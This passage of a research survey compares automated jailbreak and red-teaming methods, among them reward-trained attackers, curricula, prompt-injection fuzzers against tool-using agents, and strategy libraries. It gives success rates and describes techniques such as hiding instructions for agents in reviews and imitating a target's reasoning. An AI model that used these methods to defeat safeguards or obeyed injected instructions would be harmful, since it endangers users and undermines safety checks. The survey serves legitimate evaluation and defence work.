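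A search can also drift from the original request when it rewards the wrong condition. THREAT rewards prompts that look safe, and the easiest way to look safe is to ask for something safe. *OrchJail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which attacks agents that make images by calling several tools in turn, treats refusal and irrelevance as separate failures to try to prevent this. If the agent refuses, a language model rewrites the prompt to make it more acceptable. If the image doesn't match the request, the model gets a different instruction, which is to restore the missing content using the original request as a guide.

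OrchJail also scores each new prompt from 0 to 1 on its chance of getting past the safeguards, its closeness to the original request, and its chance of triggering a useful sequence of tools. It adds the three scores and sends the prompt with the highest total, so a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. A prompt with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 would beat one with 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, although it has drifted far from the original request. Such a prompt can still count as a success, because the success formula compares the image with the current prompt instead of the original request. Chen and colleagues report higher success rates than four earlier methods on three agents, but some of those successes could come from prompts that had drifted in this way. Requiring a minimum score for closeness to the original request would be safer than adding that score to the total.

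### Investigator agents

An investigator agent is a language model trained to write prompts that elicit a specified output from another model. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains one in three stages.

1. They collect ordinary prompts and the target's answers, then train the investigator to work backwards from an answer to a prompt.
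2. The investigator writes several prompts for each desired output. Training favours those that make the target more likely to produce it.
3. They repeat the second stage with a penalty for strategies that the investigator has already found, so that it looks for new ones.

One of their tasks is about as specific as an objective can be, since the target must reproduce a harmful sentence word for word. If the sentence has 20 tokens and the target would choose each correct token with probability 0.5, it produces the whole sentence about once in a million attempts. The investigator's reward, however, is the logarithm of the sentence's probability:

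$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_i$ is the $i$th token of the sentence $y$. The logarithm turns a product of 20 probabilities into a sum, so a prompt earns credit for making even one token more likely. This is partial credit in its most detailed form, but it requires access to the target's token probabilities.

Before the second stage, the investigator succeeded on 2.6% of the exact sentences and 42% of the broader behaviours. After training, it succeeded on nearly all of both. The table shows the results with up to 25 prompts per objective, including those on models the investigator hadn't trained against.

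| Target | Exact sentences | Behaviours | Behaviours, synthetic starting data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the system message | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the user's message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

The more specific objective was harder to achieve before training and on unfamiliar targets, but training with detailed feedback almost eliminated the difference on the target used in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the judge for the behaviours sometimes counts failures as successes, so part of the remaining gap may come from judging errors.

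When the objective is an exact sentence, the attacker can also simply ask the target to repeat it, which is one of the first strategies the investigator learned. An attacker seeking information it doesn't already have can't do this, even if its objective has far fewer conditions. Wallace and colleagues close a similar loophole by rejecting jailbreaks that already contain the prohibited content and only ask the target to translate it, for example.

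#### Splitting the objective

For objectives described in words, Li and colleagues split the task between two models. The first writes a response that would satisfy the description, such as a plausible table of temperatures and rain in the Lisbon example. The second searches for a prompt that makes the target give that response.

The two-model method was compared with training a single model to write the prompt directly from the description. The test used harmless descriptions based on ordinary conversations, and the score was the average log-probability that a response satisfied the description. Training the single model did not improve on the starting score of −1.13. The two-model method reached −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 for the original prompts from those conversations. This raised a typical response's probability of satisfying the description from about 32% to 50%.

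This is clear evidence for splitting the objective, although it comes from a small model and harmless requests. The method also works only if the first model can write a suitable response. For a harmful request, writing one may require the knowledge the attacker is trying to obtain.

### Easier objectives first

Another remedy is to start with an easier version of the problem and make it harder as the investigator improves. Burzyński and colleagues train a small set of additional weights that stops the target from refusing, then train the investigator against this weakened target. Whenever the average score in a batch reaches 60 out of 100, they reduce the strength of the added weights by a fifth, until the investigator faces the original target.

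They chose four behaviours for each target, all involving instructions for making drugs, explosives or chemical weapons. An untrained investigator had failed on every one in thousands of attempts, although the weakened target readily complied. The table gives the range of success rates per attempt across the four behaviours, averaged over three training runs.

| Target | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum |
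|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-4-31B without reasoning | 0% | 0–10% | under 1% to 50% |
| Gemma-4-31B with reasoning | 0% | 0% | under 1% to 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0–16% | 0% | 26–61% |

PRBO, the propensity bound, is an earlier method for dealing with sparse rewards. It scores responses from the weakened target and adjusts the reward by how likely the original target was to give them. The curriculum did better than PRBO on every behaviour, though on some of the Gemma behaviours the curriculum hardly worked either.

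In a separate test on one behaviour, Burzyński and colleagues used two steps instead of five. All three runs got as far as the original target and then failed, apparently because the last jump was too large. Ten steps worked about as well as five. Moving on too early was also risky, since one of three runs failed when the score required to move on was only 20.

Training on several behaviours at once can have a similar effect, because what the investigator learns from succeeding on the easy ones may help with the hard ones. After training on eight behaviours, the investigators attempted 39 new ones. On gpt-oss-120b, direct training succeeded on 56.4% of attempts, the curriculum on 54.3% and PRBO on 62.8%. On Gemma, the figures were 7.0%, 44.2% and 60.0%. PRBO did best on both models, although it had nearly always failed on single behaviours. Part of the improvement comes from the easier test,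 since the single behaviours had been selected for their difficulty. Still, the results suggest that neither remedy is better in every case.

Results on strict objectives also depend heavily on the judge. Burzyński and colleagues had other models rescore a sample of responses, and these models matched the original verdict 78–90% of the time. In a repeat run, the original judge gave the same verdict only 93% of the time. No human expert checked whether the instructions in the responses would work.

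All of this requires the target's weights, which a black-box attacker doesn't have, but they can make the request easier instead. Boundary Point Jailbreaking starts with corrupted versions of a harmful request and gradually restores the original text as its prompts improve.

### When success is one particular action

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send email or browse the web. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a product review, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The attack usually succeeds only if the agent takes one particular action, such as sending private data to a chosen address. The evaluator can check the recipient's inbox for the data, which is more reliable than a judge's opinion of a text.

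AgentVigil, by Wang and colleagues, adapts GPTFuzzer to this problem. It starts with attack templates from earlier research, websites and the team's own ideas, and uses the same five mutation operators. It tries each new template on many tasks and scores it by the share of tasks on which it succeeds, plus a bonus for any task on which no earlier template had succeeded. The feedback for each task is still yes or no, but a template that works occasionally can score higher than one that never works.

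| Test set and agent's model | Benchmark's own attack | Starting collection | After fuzzing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

On AgentDojo, the starting collection accounts for 25 of the 33 points gained over the benchmark's attack, and fuzzing for the other eight. On VWA-adv, the two contribute about equally, though the paper gives the final result there as 70% in one place and 60% in another. When Wang and colleagues started AgentVigil from the benchmark's own prompts on AgentDojo, the search stopped improving after about four of its ten rounds and ended well below the full version. A collection that suits one model can be a poor choice for another. The prompts tuned on o3-mini succeeded on 3% of tasks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the benchmark's simpler attack succeeded on 12%.

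*VeriGrey* (2026) adds intermediate feedback within a task. It starts from a simple template and records the sequence of tools that the agent calls. If a prompt fails but triggers a new sequence, the program keeps it for further mutation, much as a software fuzzer keeps an input that reaches new code. The program could therefore keep a prompt that gets the agent to open the right file but not to send it. This method requires a record of the agent's tool calls, which an outside attacker may not have.

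GPT-Red, the attacker by Wallace and colleagues, tests each attack on the target and uses the result to revise it. Its starting text describes the scenario, the required action and the part of the input that it may change. In one experiment, where the goal was to make a target disobey its developer's instructions, an untrained attacker model that could revise its attempts did better than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and its lead grew with the number of queries. The attacker had more information for revising its attempts than PAIR's attacker does, because it also received a judge's feedback and the target's token probabilities.

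GPT-Red's training helped most on the harder objectives. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, which lacked that training, ten tasks that involved stealing simulated data from a coding agent. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also achieved all three of its assigned objectives against a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, including cancelling another customer's order.

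Newer targets resist these attacks much better. In a test of indirect prompt injections, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. OpenAI had trained that model on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might do better.

### Do seeds matter more for complex objectives?

The claim that seeds matter more for complex objectives is an inference, because none of these studies varies the seed and the number of conditions together. AgentVigil tested two starting collections on one kind of objective. Li and colleagues changed the investigator's starting data from real conversations, which may include human-written jailbreaks, to synthetic ones. However, they tested the transfer to other models only for behaviours, not for exact sentences.

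When rewards are sparse, a good seed can save more queries if the objective has many conditions. Suppose that a seed already meets three of ten conditions, that mutation preserves them, and that $q = 0.5$. With a yes-or-no judge, the average search falls from 1,024 queries to 128. If the objective had only one condition, even a perfect seed would save just one query on average. AgentVigil's early plateau is consistent with this, since a search can't easily improve on weak templates when it gets little feedback about its failures.

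However, the advantage depends on the feedback. If the search can meet the conditions one at a time, the same seed reduces the average only from 20 queries to 14. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With detailed feedback, the investigator reached 100% on its training target from either set of starting data. On GPT-4o and Claude, which it couldn't train against, it did much worse when it started from the synthetic data.

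A general-purpose seed may also help with only some of the conditions. Most published templates aim to prevent a refusal and don't help with the format of a table or the choice of a tool. They can even make a condition harder to meet, as a 300-token template would if the prompt had to be short. The seed can also have a strong effect when the objective is simple. GPTFuzzer's attacks only had to obtain a harmful answer, yet its best starting pool succeeded on more than twice as many behaviours as its worst. The inference is most plausible for a black-box search with yes-or-no feedback and a seed written for the particular objective.

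## Can a trained attacker do without hand-written seeds?

Training can replace hand-written templates and worked examples, but not everything that people supply. Several attackers from 2025 and 2026 started with little more than a safety policy or a list of harmful requests and learned the rest by trial and error. The hard part is getting varied prompts, because an attacker trained only to succeed tends to find a few that work and repeat them.

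### How an attacker learns

PAIR and Red-TTT start afresh with each behaviour. An attacker trained in advance can use what it learned from one behaviour on the next.

Training usually has two stages. In the first, supervised learning, the attacker model learns to imitate prompts that have already worked. People often write those prompts, so hand-written seeds can enter through the training data. In the second, reinforcement learning, the attacker writes its own prompts, the target answers them, and the judge's score is the reward.

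Many recent methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares prompts written for the same behaviour. A prompt with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more probable and prompts with a negative advantage less probable.

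Suppose the attacker writes 16 prompts for the Lisbon forecast and four of them work. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is 0 and the attacker learns nothing. A supervised stage helps by making some early successes likely.

Reinforcement learning alone doesn't remove the need for hand-written seeds. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) studied the design of RLbreaker, which learns only how to mutate templates from a hand-written pool. A graded reward worked better than a yes-or-no one on Llama-3.2-1B (36.8% against 32.4%) but worse on Qwen3-4B (46.4% against 63.1%). They suggest that graded rewards help when successes are rare and can mislead the attacker when they aren't. Raising the number of mutation operators from five to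 ten lowered the success rate, probably because the attacker had more choices to learn about.

### Why the attacks narrow

Plain reward training maximises the average reward and gives no extra reward for finding a different prompt that also works. Small differences in success rate between styles of attack can therefore lead to large differences in how often the attacker uses them. Suppose style A works 30% of the time and style B 20%, and each update multiplies a style's share of the prompts in proportion to its success rate. Starting from equal shares, A would make up 98% of the prompts after ten updates, even though B still works 20% of the time.

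Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three training runs. The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, received the target behaviour and a statement that this was an authorised safety test, but no strategies or examples, and it was rewarded only for success. After 24 updates, the median success rate in training had risen from about 4% to 40%, while the average distance in meaning between prompts for the same behaviour had fallen to 61–63% of its original value. In two of the runs, this distance first rose well above where it started, so a short experiment could have missed the decline.

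The target was also learning in those runs, so it might have caused the narrowing by blocking all but a few kinds of attack. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by keeping the target fixed. The attacks narrowed sooner, to 50% of their original diversity after 12 updates, compared with 89% when the target kept learning. Prompts that resembled an earlier success also worked 10–15 percentage points more often than prompts that resembled a failure, so the reward consistently favors prompts like those that worked before. This makes the reward the most likely cause, but each condition had only one run, and no run changed the reward.

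The obvious remedy is to add a bonus for prompts that differ from earlier ones. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that such a bonus slightly lowered success on familiar tasks but raised it on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, the bonus made training collapse for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. OpenAI has described the same difficulty in older automated attackers, which tended to either repeat known strategies or produce new ones that didn't work.

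### Sampling in proportion to the reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, has a different aim. It learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{R(y)}{Z}.$$

Here $R(y)$ is the reward for prompt $y$, and $Z$ is the sum of the rewards for all possible prompts. If only three prompts existed, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a GFlowNet would write them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time, while a perfect reward maximiser would always write the first.

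*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) applied this idea to jailbreaking. The GFlowNet was hard to tune, so a second stage trained a fresh copy of the attacker on the successful prompts collected in the first.

One source of trouble is $Z$, which nobody can calculate for real prompts. Earlier versions estimated it during training, and errors in the estimate could make the attacker collapse onto a few prompts. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, removed it by comparing prompts in pairs. Their method, developed at KAIST and Naver, minimises

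$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right]^2.$$

If two prompts have rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, this quantity is zero when the attacker is twice as likely to write the first. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be noise. It gives no reward to prompts that contain very improbable words, because the judge sometimes gives gibberish a moderate score.

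Kwon and colleagues generated 1,024 prompts with each method and sent them to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. They grouped successful prompts with similar meanings and counted each group as one distinct attack.

| Attacker | Successful prompts | Distinct attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| PPO, a standard reward-maximising method | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a bonus for novelty | 36.8% | 4 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
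| Rainbow Teaming, which fills a fixed grid of styles and topics | 66.1% | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

PPO's high success rate came from about three ideas. Adding a novelty bonus lowered that rate and added little variety. Almost all of Jailbreak-R1's successes were different from one another, but Kwon and colleagues hadn't retrained it for this target.

Much of the improvement over the earlier GFlowNet came from excluding gibberish. In separate tests, this change alone raised the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67. Pairwise comparison raised it to 108, and ignoring small differences raised it to 121.

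The variety also helped defence. After safety training on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, the target failed on only 0.03% of the earlier GFlowNet's prompts, whereas a target trained on the earlier GFlowNet's attacks still failed on 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's.

On targets it hadn't trained against, Stable-GFlowNet succeeded with 15% of prompts on Gemma 3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B, 18% on Qwen3-4B and 51% on gpt-oss-20B. (The paper prints the last two as 0.18 and 0.51 in a percentage column, but they appear to be fractions, since 90 distinct successes out of 1,024 prompts is far more than 0.51%.) The Llama result varied greatly between runs. These attackers could choose what to ask for, and any harmful answer counted, so their prompts differ partly in subject. That kind of variety wouldn't help an evaluator who needs several ways to elicit one particular behaviour.

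### Jailbreak-Zero: starting from a policy

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the definitions in a safety policy instead of a list of requests. It uses Llama Guard's policy, which has 14 categories of harm, and applies the same method to each category.

1. The attacker model, Gemma 3-27B, receives the category's name and definition, with a general instruction to get past the target's safeguards. It receives no list of strategies and no worked examples. It writes 20,000 prompts.
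2. The program sends each prompt to the target, Llama 3.1-8B, five times. Llama Guard judges whether each response breaks the policy.
3. A prompt counts as a success only if all five responses do.
4. The program pairs successful prompts with prompts that scored three or less. It then trains the attacker to prefer the successful ones.

The untrained version of the attack stops after the third step. The fourth step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better prompt in each pair relative to the worse one. Here DPO learns from a stored set of pairs, while GRPO uses new prompts after every update.

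Hu and colleagues measured four things:

- Coverage is the number of categories in which more than 10% of prompts succeed.
- The success rate is the average over all 14 categories.
- Diversity is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per category.
- Fidelity compares the prompts with those of real users. A language model trained on real prompts measures how surprising each set is. A score of 0.5 means that the attacker's prompts are about twice as surprising as real ones.

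| Attacker | Categories covered | Success rate | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to avoid an earlier topic | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Untrained, steered towards users' wording | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Trained on a random sample of pairs | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained after removing near-duplicates | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
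| Trained with extra pairs favouring realistic wording | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained with both changes | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Without training, every gain in variety or realism lowered the success rate. Training on a random sample more than doubled the success rate but slightly reduced variety and realism. Removing near-duplicates from the training pairs then almost doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by less than four points. An evaluator can therefore adjust this trade-off by choosing which pairs to train on.

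In the table, the attacker trained with both changes beat the untrained one on every measure. That does not establish Hu and colleagues' claim that the result is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no measure could improve without another getting worse. The diversity score also counts topics, so an attacker could score well by using one technique on many subjects.

To test whether the training carried over, Hu and colleagues trained the attacker on the nine categories that the untrained attacker had covered and tested it on the other five. Success rose two- to fourfold on both groups. Results on the unseen categories got worse with more than 3,000 pairs per category, so they settled on 2,000. The test is good evidence that the attacker learned something it could use on new subjects, but the gain may be slightly overstated because the unseen categories helped to choose this setting and the target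 and judge stayed the same.

The attacker also kept working when the target was trained on its attacks. Over two rounds of safety training, the untrained attacker's success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7%, while that of an attacker retrained after each round fell from 48.4% to 39.4%.

#### Results on specific requests

Hu and colleagues also ran the untrained version on 200 HarmBench behaviours. It wrote 1,000 prompts per behaviour, tried them on two small open-weight models, and sent the best 30 to the real target. It succeeded on 99.5% of behaviours against GPT-4o and 96% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On newer models, it reached 87.5% on gpt-oss-120B, 56.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14–23% on GPT-5 with little reasoning. It had no successes against GPT-5 with medium reasoning, but the service rejected most of the prompts with an error, so that result may reflect a filter more than the model itself.

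With the same attacker model and an equal number of calls to it, Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 92% of behaviours against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 28% for PAIR and 37.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Hu and colleagues conclude that parallel sampling works better than refinement. However, the call count excludes the trial runs on the small models, which Jailbreak-Zero used to select its prompts. The other methods had no such selection step.

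### Jailbreak-R1: with and without human examples

In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained one attacker with human examples and one without. Their experiment comes closest to measuring how much hand-written seeds help. Both attackers use Qwen2.5-7B, and the full version has three stages.

1. The model imitates 2,000 attacks based on jailbreaks that people had used in practice. Each example includes a plan as well as the prompt.
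2. The model writes its own prompts, without a target. A prompt earns a reward for still asking for the required behaviour and a bonus for differing from the others in its group.
3. The model attacks weakened versions of a target, starting with the weakest. Success earns a reward and the same diversity bonus. Failure earns nothing, however original the prompt.

The other version, Jailbreak-R1-Zero, skips the imitation stage and so uses no human examples. Averaged over eight targets on HarmBench, it succeeded on 55.9% of behaviours, compared with 65.2% for the full version, 52.3% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 45.6% for TAP. Its prompts were less varied than the full version's on every target.

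The human examples helped most on Gemini 2.0, where they raised the success rate from 30.5% to 47%, and on Llama-3-8B, where it rose from 42% to 58.5%. They did not help on Vicuna, where the version without them did two points better. An attacker can apparently find enough successful prompts on its own when the target is weak.

These figures are weak evidence of how either attacker would perform on new behaviours. Guo and colleagues drew their training requests from a pool that included 397 HarmBench entries, so the training data for both attackers probably included many of the test behaviours.

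### Training against changing opponents

Jailbreak-R1's weakened targets are a simple form of the curriculum that Burzyński and colleagues developed further in October 2026. Their attacker also starts without human jailbreaks. The 39 unseen behaviours in their test, like the training behaviours, all involved drugs, explosives or weapons of mass destruction, so its success on them doesn't show that it would work for other kinds of harm.

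The curriculum makes successes more frequent but doesn't keep them varied. Burzyński and colleagues normally add a penalty that keeps the attacker close to its original way of writing. Without the penalty, two of three runs ended with the attacker writing almost the same prompt every time. Its scores stayed about as high, so a success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. Separate runs also arrived at similar strategies, such as casting the target as an expert or teacher.

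OpenAI's GPT-Red trains against several opponents at once, and they learn alongside it. Wallace and colleagues call this self-play. In each round, the attacker tries out attacks on one target and then submits a final one. The attacker receives a reward if its final attack is valid and works, and the target receives a reward if it resists the attack and finishes its original task.

In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then added targets with different weaknesses, so that no single attack would work on all of them. When they trained an attacker against nine fixed targets, the attacks it wrote for one often failed on others, which suggests it had learned to look for each target's weaknesses. This fits Tava's finding that retraining a single target delays the narrowing without preventing it. However, the evidence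 that the finished GPT-Red's attacks are diverse comes from reading them, not from a measure like Tava's.

GPT-Red did well in scenarios it had not trained on. OpenAI reports that it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human participants. Some of this lead came from being able to test attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better once it could test its attacks.

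An early version of GPT-Red also found a type of attack new to its developers, in which the inserted text imitates the target's own reasoning. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Its discovery is the clearest sign that a trained attacker can go beyond the methods people give it. But GPT-Red trained mostly on prompt injection and less on the harmful requests that jailbreak benchmarks test.

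### When is an untrained model enough?

Training an attacker is worthwhile only if it couldn't find the same prompts by sampling. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares LIAR, a method that requires no training, with AdvPrompter, which trains a model to write additions to harmful requests. LIAR uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue the request with up to 30 tokens, sends the extended request to the target, and repeats this up to $N$ times. The results are averages over six mostly older targets, with 104 AdvBench behaviours.

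| Attacker | Success in 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Preparation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AdvPrompter, trained | 46.0% | 73.4% | 87.0% | 22 hours |
| LIAR, untrained | 32.7% | 60.0% | 79.5% | 37 seconds |

Ten attempts with the untrained method succeed more often than one with the trained method, and the gap between the methods shrinks from about 13 points to 7.5 by the hundredth attempt. But if every request and target had been equally difficult, LIAR's success rate after ten attempts would have been 98% rather than 60%. Some cases must therefore have been much harder than others, and training could help most with those.

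Beetham and colleagues also offer a theory of how close sampling comes to an ideal attacker. Their main theorem bounds the gap between the two:

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*, \rho_0)}{N-1}.$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the untrained model, $\rho^*$ is the ideal attacker, and KL measures how much the ideal attacker's choice of prompts differs from the untrained model's. The gap shrinks as the two become more alike and as the attack draws more samples.

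This can't be a general guarantee about success rates. Suppose that one in a million of the untrained model's prompts works, and that the ideal attacker is the same model restricted to the prompts that work. The KL divergence is then $\ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8$, so with $N = 100$ the bound is 0.14. But 100 samples have only a 0.01% chance of including a prompt that works, while the ideal attacker always succeeds, so the true gap in success rate is almost 1.

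A bound of this form does hold if the reward depends on a prompt's rank, specifically on the logarithm of the share of the untrained model's prompts that score lower. It guarantees that the best of many samples will be close to the best prompts the model tends to write, but those may still fail to jailbreak the target. In practice, sampling is enough when the share of the model's prompts that work is large enough for the attacker to find one in the attempts available. Training helps by raising that share.

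Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026, also needed no human-written seeds to attack the classifiers guarding deployed models, though it triggered many flags.

### What takes the seed's place?

None of these attackers starts from nothing. The table lists the main materials that each received before it began to learn or sample.

| Attacker | Material supplied | Base model |
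|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-Zero | Policy definitions and a general instruction | Gemma 3-27B |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Human-derived attacks and thousands of harmful requests | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Jailbreak-R1-Zero | Thousands of harmful requests and an instruction to plan before writing | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Stable-GFlowNet | Two safety datasets and a fixed instruction | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Curriculum of models | Behaviours with strict scoring guides, and examples for weakening the target | Qwen3.5-9B |
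| GPT-Red | Scenarios, objectives and rules for valid attacks | GPT-5.5 |
| LIAR | The request itself | GPT-2 |

The attacker's base model can matter far more than its instructions. In Jailbreak-Zero's tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma succeeded on 96% of behaviours with the short instruction and 96.5% with PAIR's instructions, while Vicuna-13B succeeded on 30.5% and 33%. Hand-written guidance made almost no difference when each model could write 1,000 prompts, perhaps because the models had already learned the usual techniques. The example attacks that Hu and colleagues print use familiar devices such as fiction and historical analysis, which Gemma was not given but could have learned from the human-written text in its training data.

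The base model must also comply when asked to write jailbreaks. In Burzyński and colleagues' tests on single behaviours, the attacker often refused, and direct reinforcement learning taught it nothing because it never reached a first success. The researchers had to train it not to refuse before reinforcement learning could work. This extra training supplied no jailbreak techniques.

The training requests and policy text determine which harms the attacker looks for. A policy is less restrictive than a list of requests, since the attacker can choose its own examples within a category, but it still can't direct the attacker to a kind of harm that its writers didn't think of. In Jailbreak-Zero, the judge uses the same policy to decide which answers count as harmful, so an attack that exploits a gap in the definitions would earn no reward, even if a person would call the answer harmful.

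The judge has the most direct influence, because its scores determine which prompts the attacker learns from. When Kwon and colleagues rewarded their attacker with the classifier's score alone, it learned to write gibberish that earned moderate scores and found no successful attacks. Their filter for improbable words corrected this, but it also excluded any real attack that depends on strange text. Unlike a hand-written template, which sets the starting point of the search, a rule like this restricts which prompts the search can reach.

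## Can a program search for attack strategies instead of prompts?

Yes, and several programs have found strategies that work on models released in 2026. But most of these programs start with a library of known attacks, and the search does much worse when researchers remove most of it. The programs mainly find new combinations of published techniques.

### From prompts to descriptions to code

PAIR and GPTFuzzer search for prompts using a fixed procedure for generating them. A strategy search changes part of that procedure. Some programs store strategies as short plain-language descriptions, which an attacker model reads before it writes a prompt. Others use a coding agent, a language model that can edit and run software, to rewrite the code that generates the prompts.

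| What the search changes | What it scores | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The response to one prompt | Prompts that worked or came close |
| Descriptions of strategies | The gain in score when a prompt uses the strategy | A library of descriptions, often with examples |
| Code that generates prompts | The results of a whole batch of prompts | Working versions of the code, with notes on what failed |

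In the Lisbon example, a prompt search might find one wording that gets the forecast. A search over descriptions might record that it helps to mention a planned trip, then reuse that idea for Porto. A search over code could add a rule that uses one approach for rain and another for temperatures, or a step that checks each prompt before sending it.

Scoring a strategy takes more queries than scoring a prompt, because a single success may be due to lucky wording. But a good strategy can save queries on every later behaviour.

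### AutoDAN-Turbo: a library that starts empty

An early program of this kind, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, builds a library of descriptions from its own attempts.

1. The attacker model attacks 50 requests without any strategies to guide it. A judge scores the responses, and the program logs every attempt.
2. The program picks two attempts from the log. If one scored higher, a language model describes what the better prompt did differently. The program stores this description as a strategy, with the better prompt as an example.
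3. When a later attack fails, the program looks for earlier cases in which the target gave a similar reply. It retrieves the strategies that raised the score most in those cases and passes them to the attacker model.
4. If the next attempt scores higher, the program can turn that improvement into another strategy.

The program also uses strategies that helped only a little. If the best gain among the retrieved strategies is below two points, it prompts the attacker model to avoid them and try something else.

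Liu and colleagues also tested adding seven human-designed strategies from published papers, either at the start, when the library was empty, or after 3,000 iterations had produced nothing new. The table shows success rates on HarmBench.

| Attacker model | Target | No human strategies | Added at the start | Added after the search stalled |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | 36.6% | 38.4% | 40.8% |
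| Llama-3-70B | Llama-2-7B | 34.3% | 36.3% | 39.4% |
| Gemma-7B | GPT-4-Turbo | 73.8% | 74.4% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | GPT-4-Turbo | 88.5% | 90.2% | 93.4% |

Human strategies made little difference when added at the start. They helped more when added after the search had stalled, perhaps because the attacker model could then combine them with strategies already in the library. The late addition left the library 12 to 14 strategies larger, so about half of the growth came from strategies the program built itself. The third row is unreliable, however, because the paper's main results give 83.8% instead of 73.8% for the same attacker and target without human strategies. With that baseline, the human strategies would have lowered the success rate.

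Without human strategies, the version with the Llama attacker averaged a 57.7% success rate over eight targets, compared with 33.1% for the best baseline, Rainbow Teaming. In the test, the version with the Gemma attacker averaged 6.7 queries per success, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP. But this figure excludes up to 300,000 queries used to build the strategy library, when the program made five passes over the same 400 HarmBench behaviours with up to 150 attempts per behaviour in each pass. Success rates fell by less than four points on requests from other datasets, so the library was useful beyond the behaviours used to build it.

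An attacker model that starts with an empty library can still have prior knowledge of attack strategies. One strategy that Liu and colleagues print relies on expert endorsement, as does one of PAIR's three hand-written sets of instructions. The model could have learned the idea from its training data.

### AutoRISE: an agent that edits the attack

*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) lets a coding agent rewrite the attack itself. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, may edit only one file, which contains the attack techniques, the instructions for the model that writes the prompts, and the rules for choosing among techniques. The first version of this file has nine well-known techniques.

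The search runs in five-minute cycles.

1. The agent reads the latest results and its own notes, and suggests why some prompts failed.
2. It edits the file to test that explanation.
3. A separate program, which the agent can't edit, runs the new version and scores the results.
4. If the overall score has risen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version. It records what it learned in either case.

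Three judges, GPT-5.2, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, assess each response, and an attempt counts as a success if at least two accept it. Each judge also rates the response's severity and briefly explains its verdict. The agent can therefore distinguish a plain refusal from an answer that stays on the subject but withholds the important part, and compare results by technique, target and type of harm.

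Gautam and colleagues first gave the judges StrongREJECT's scoring guide. Only about two thirds of the responses the judges accepted were harmful according to human labels, because they also accepted answers that merely discussed the topic. A new guide raised this share to 91% on 1,100 labelled responses, though the judges then missed about 14% of the harmful ones.

The overall score is

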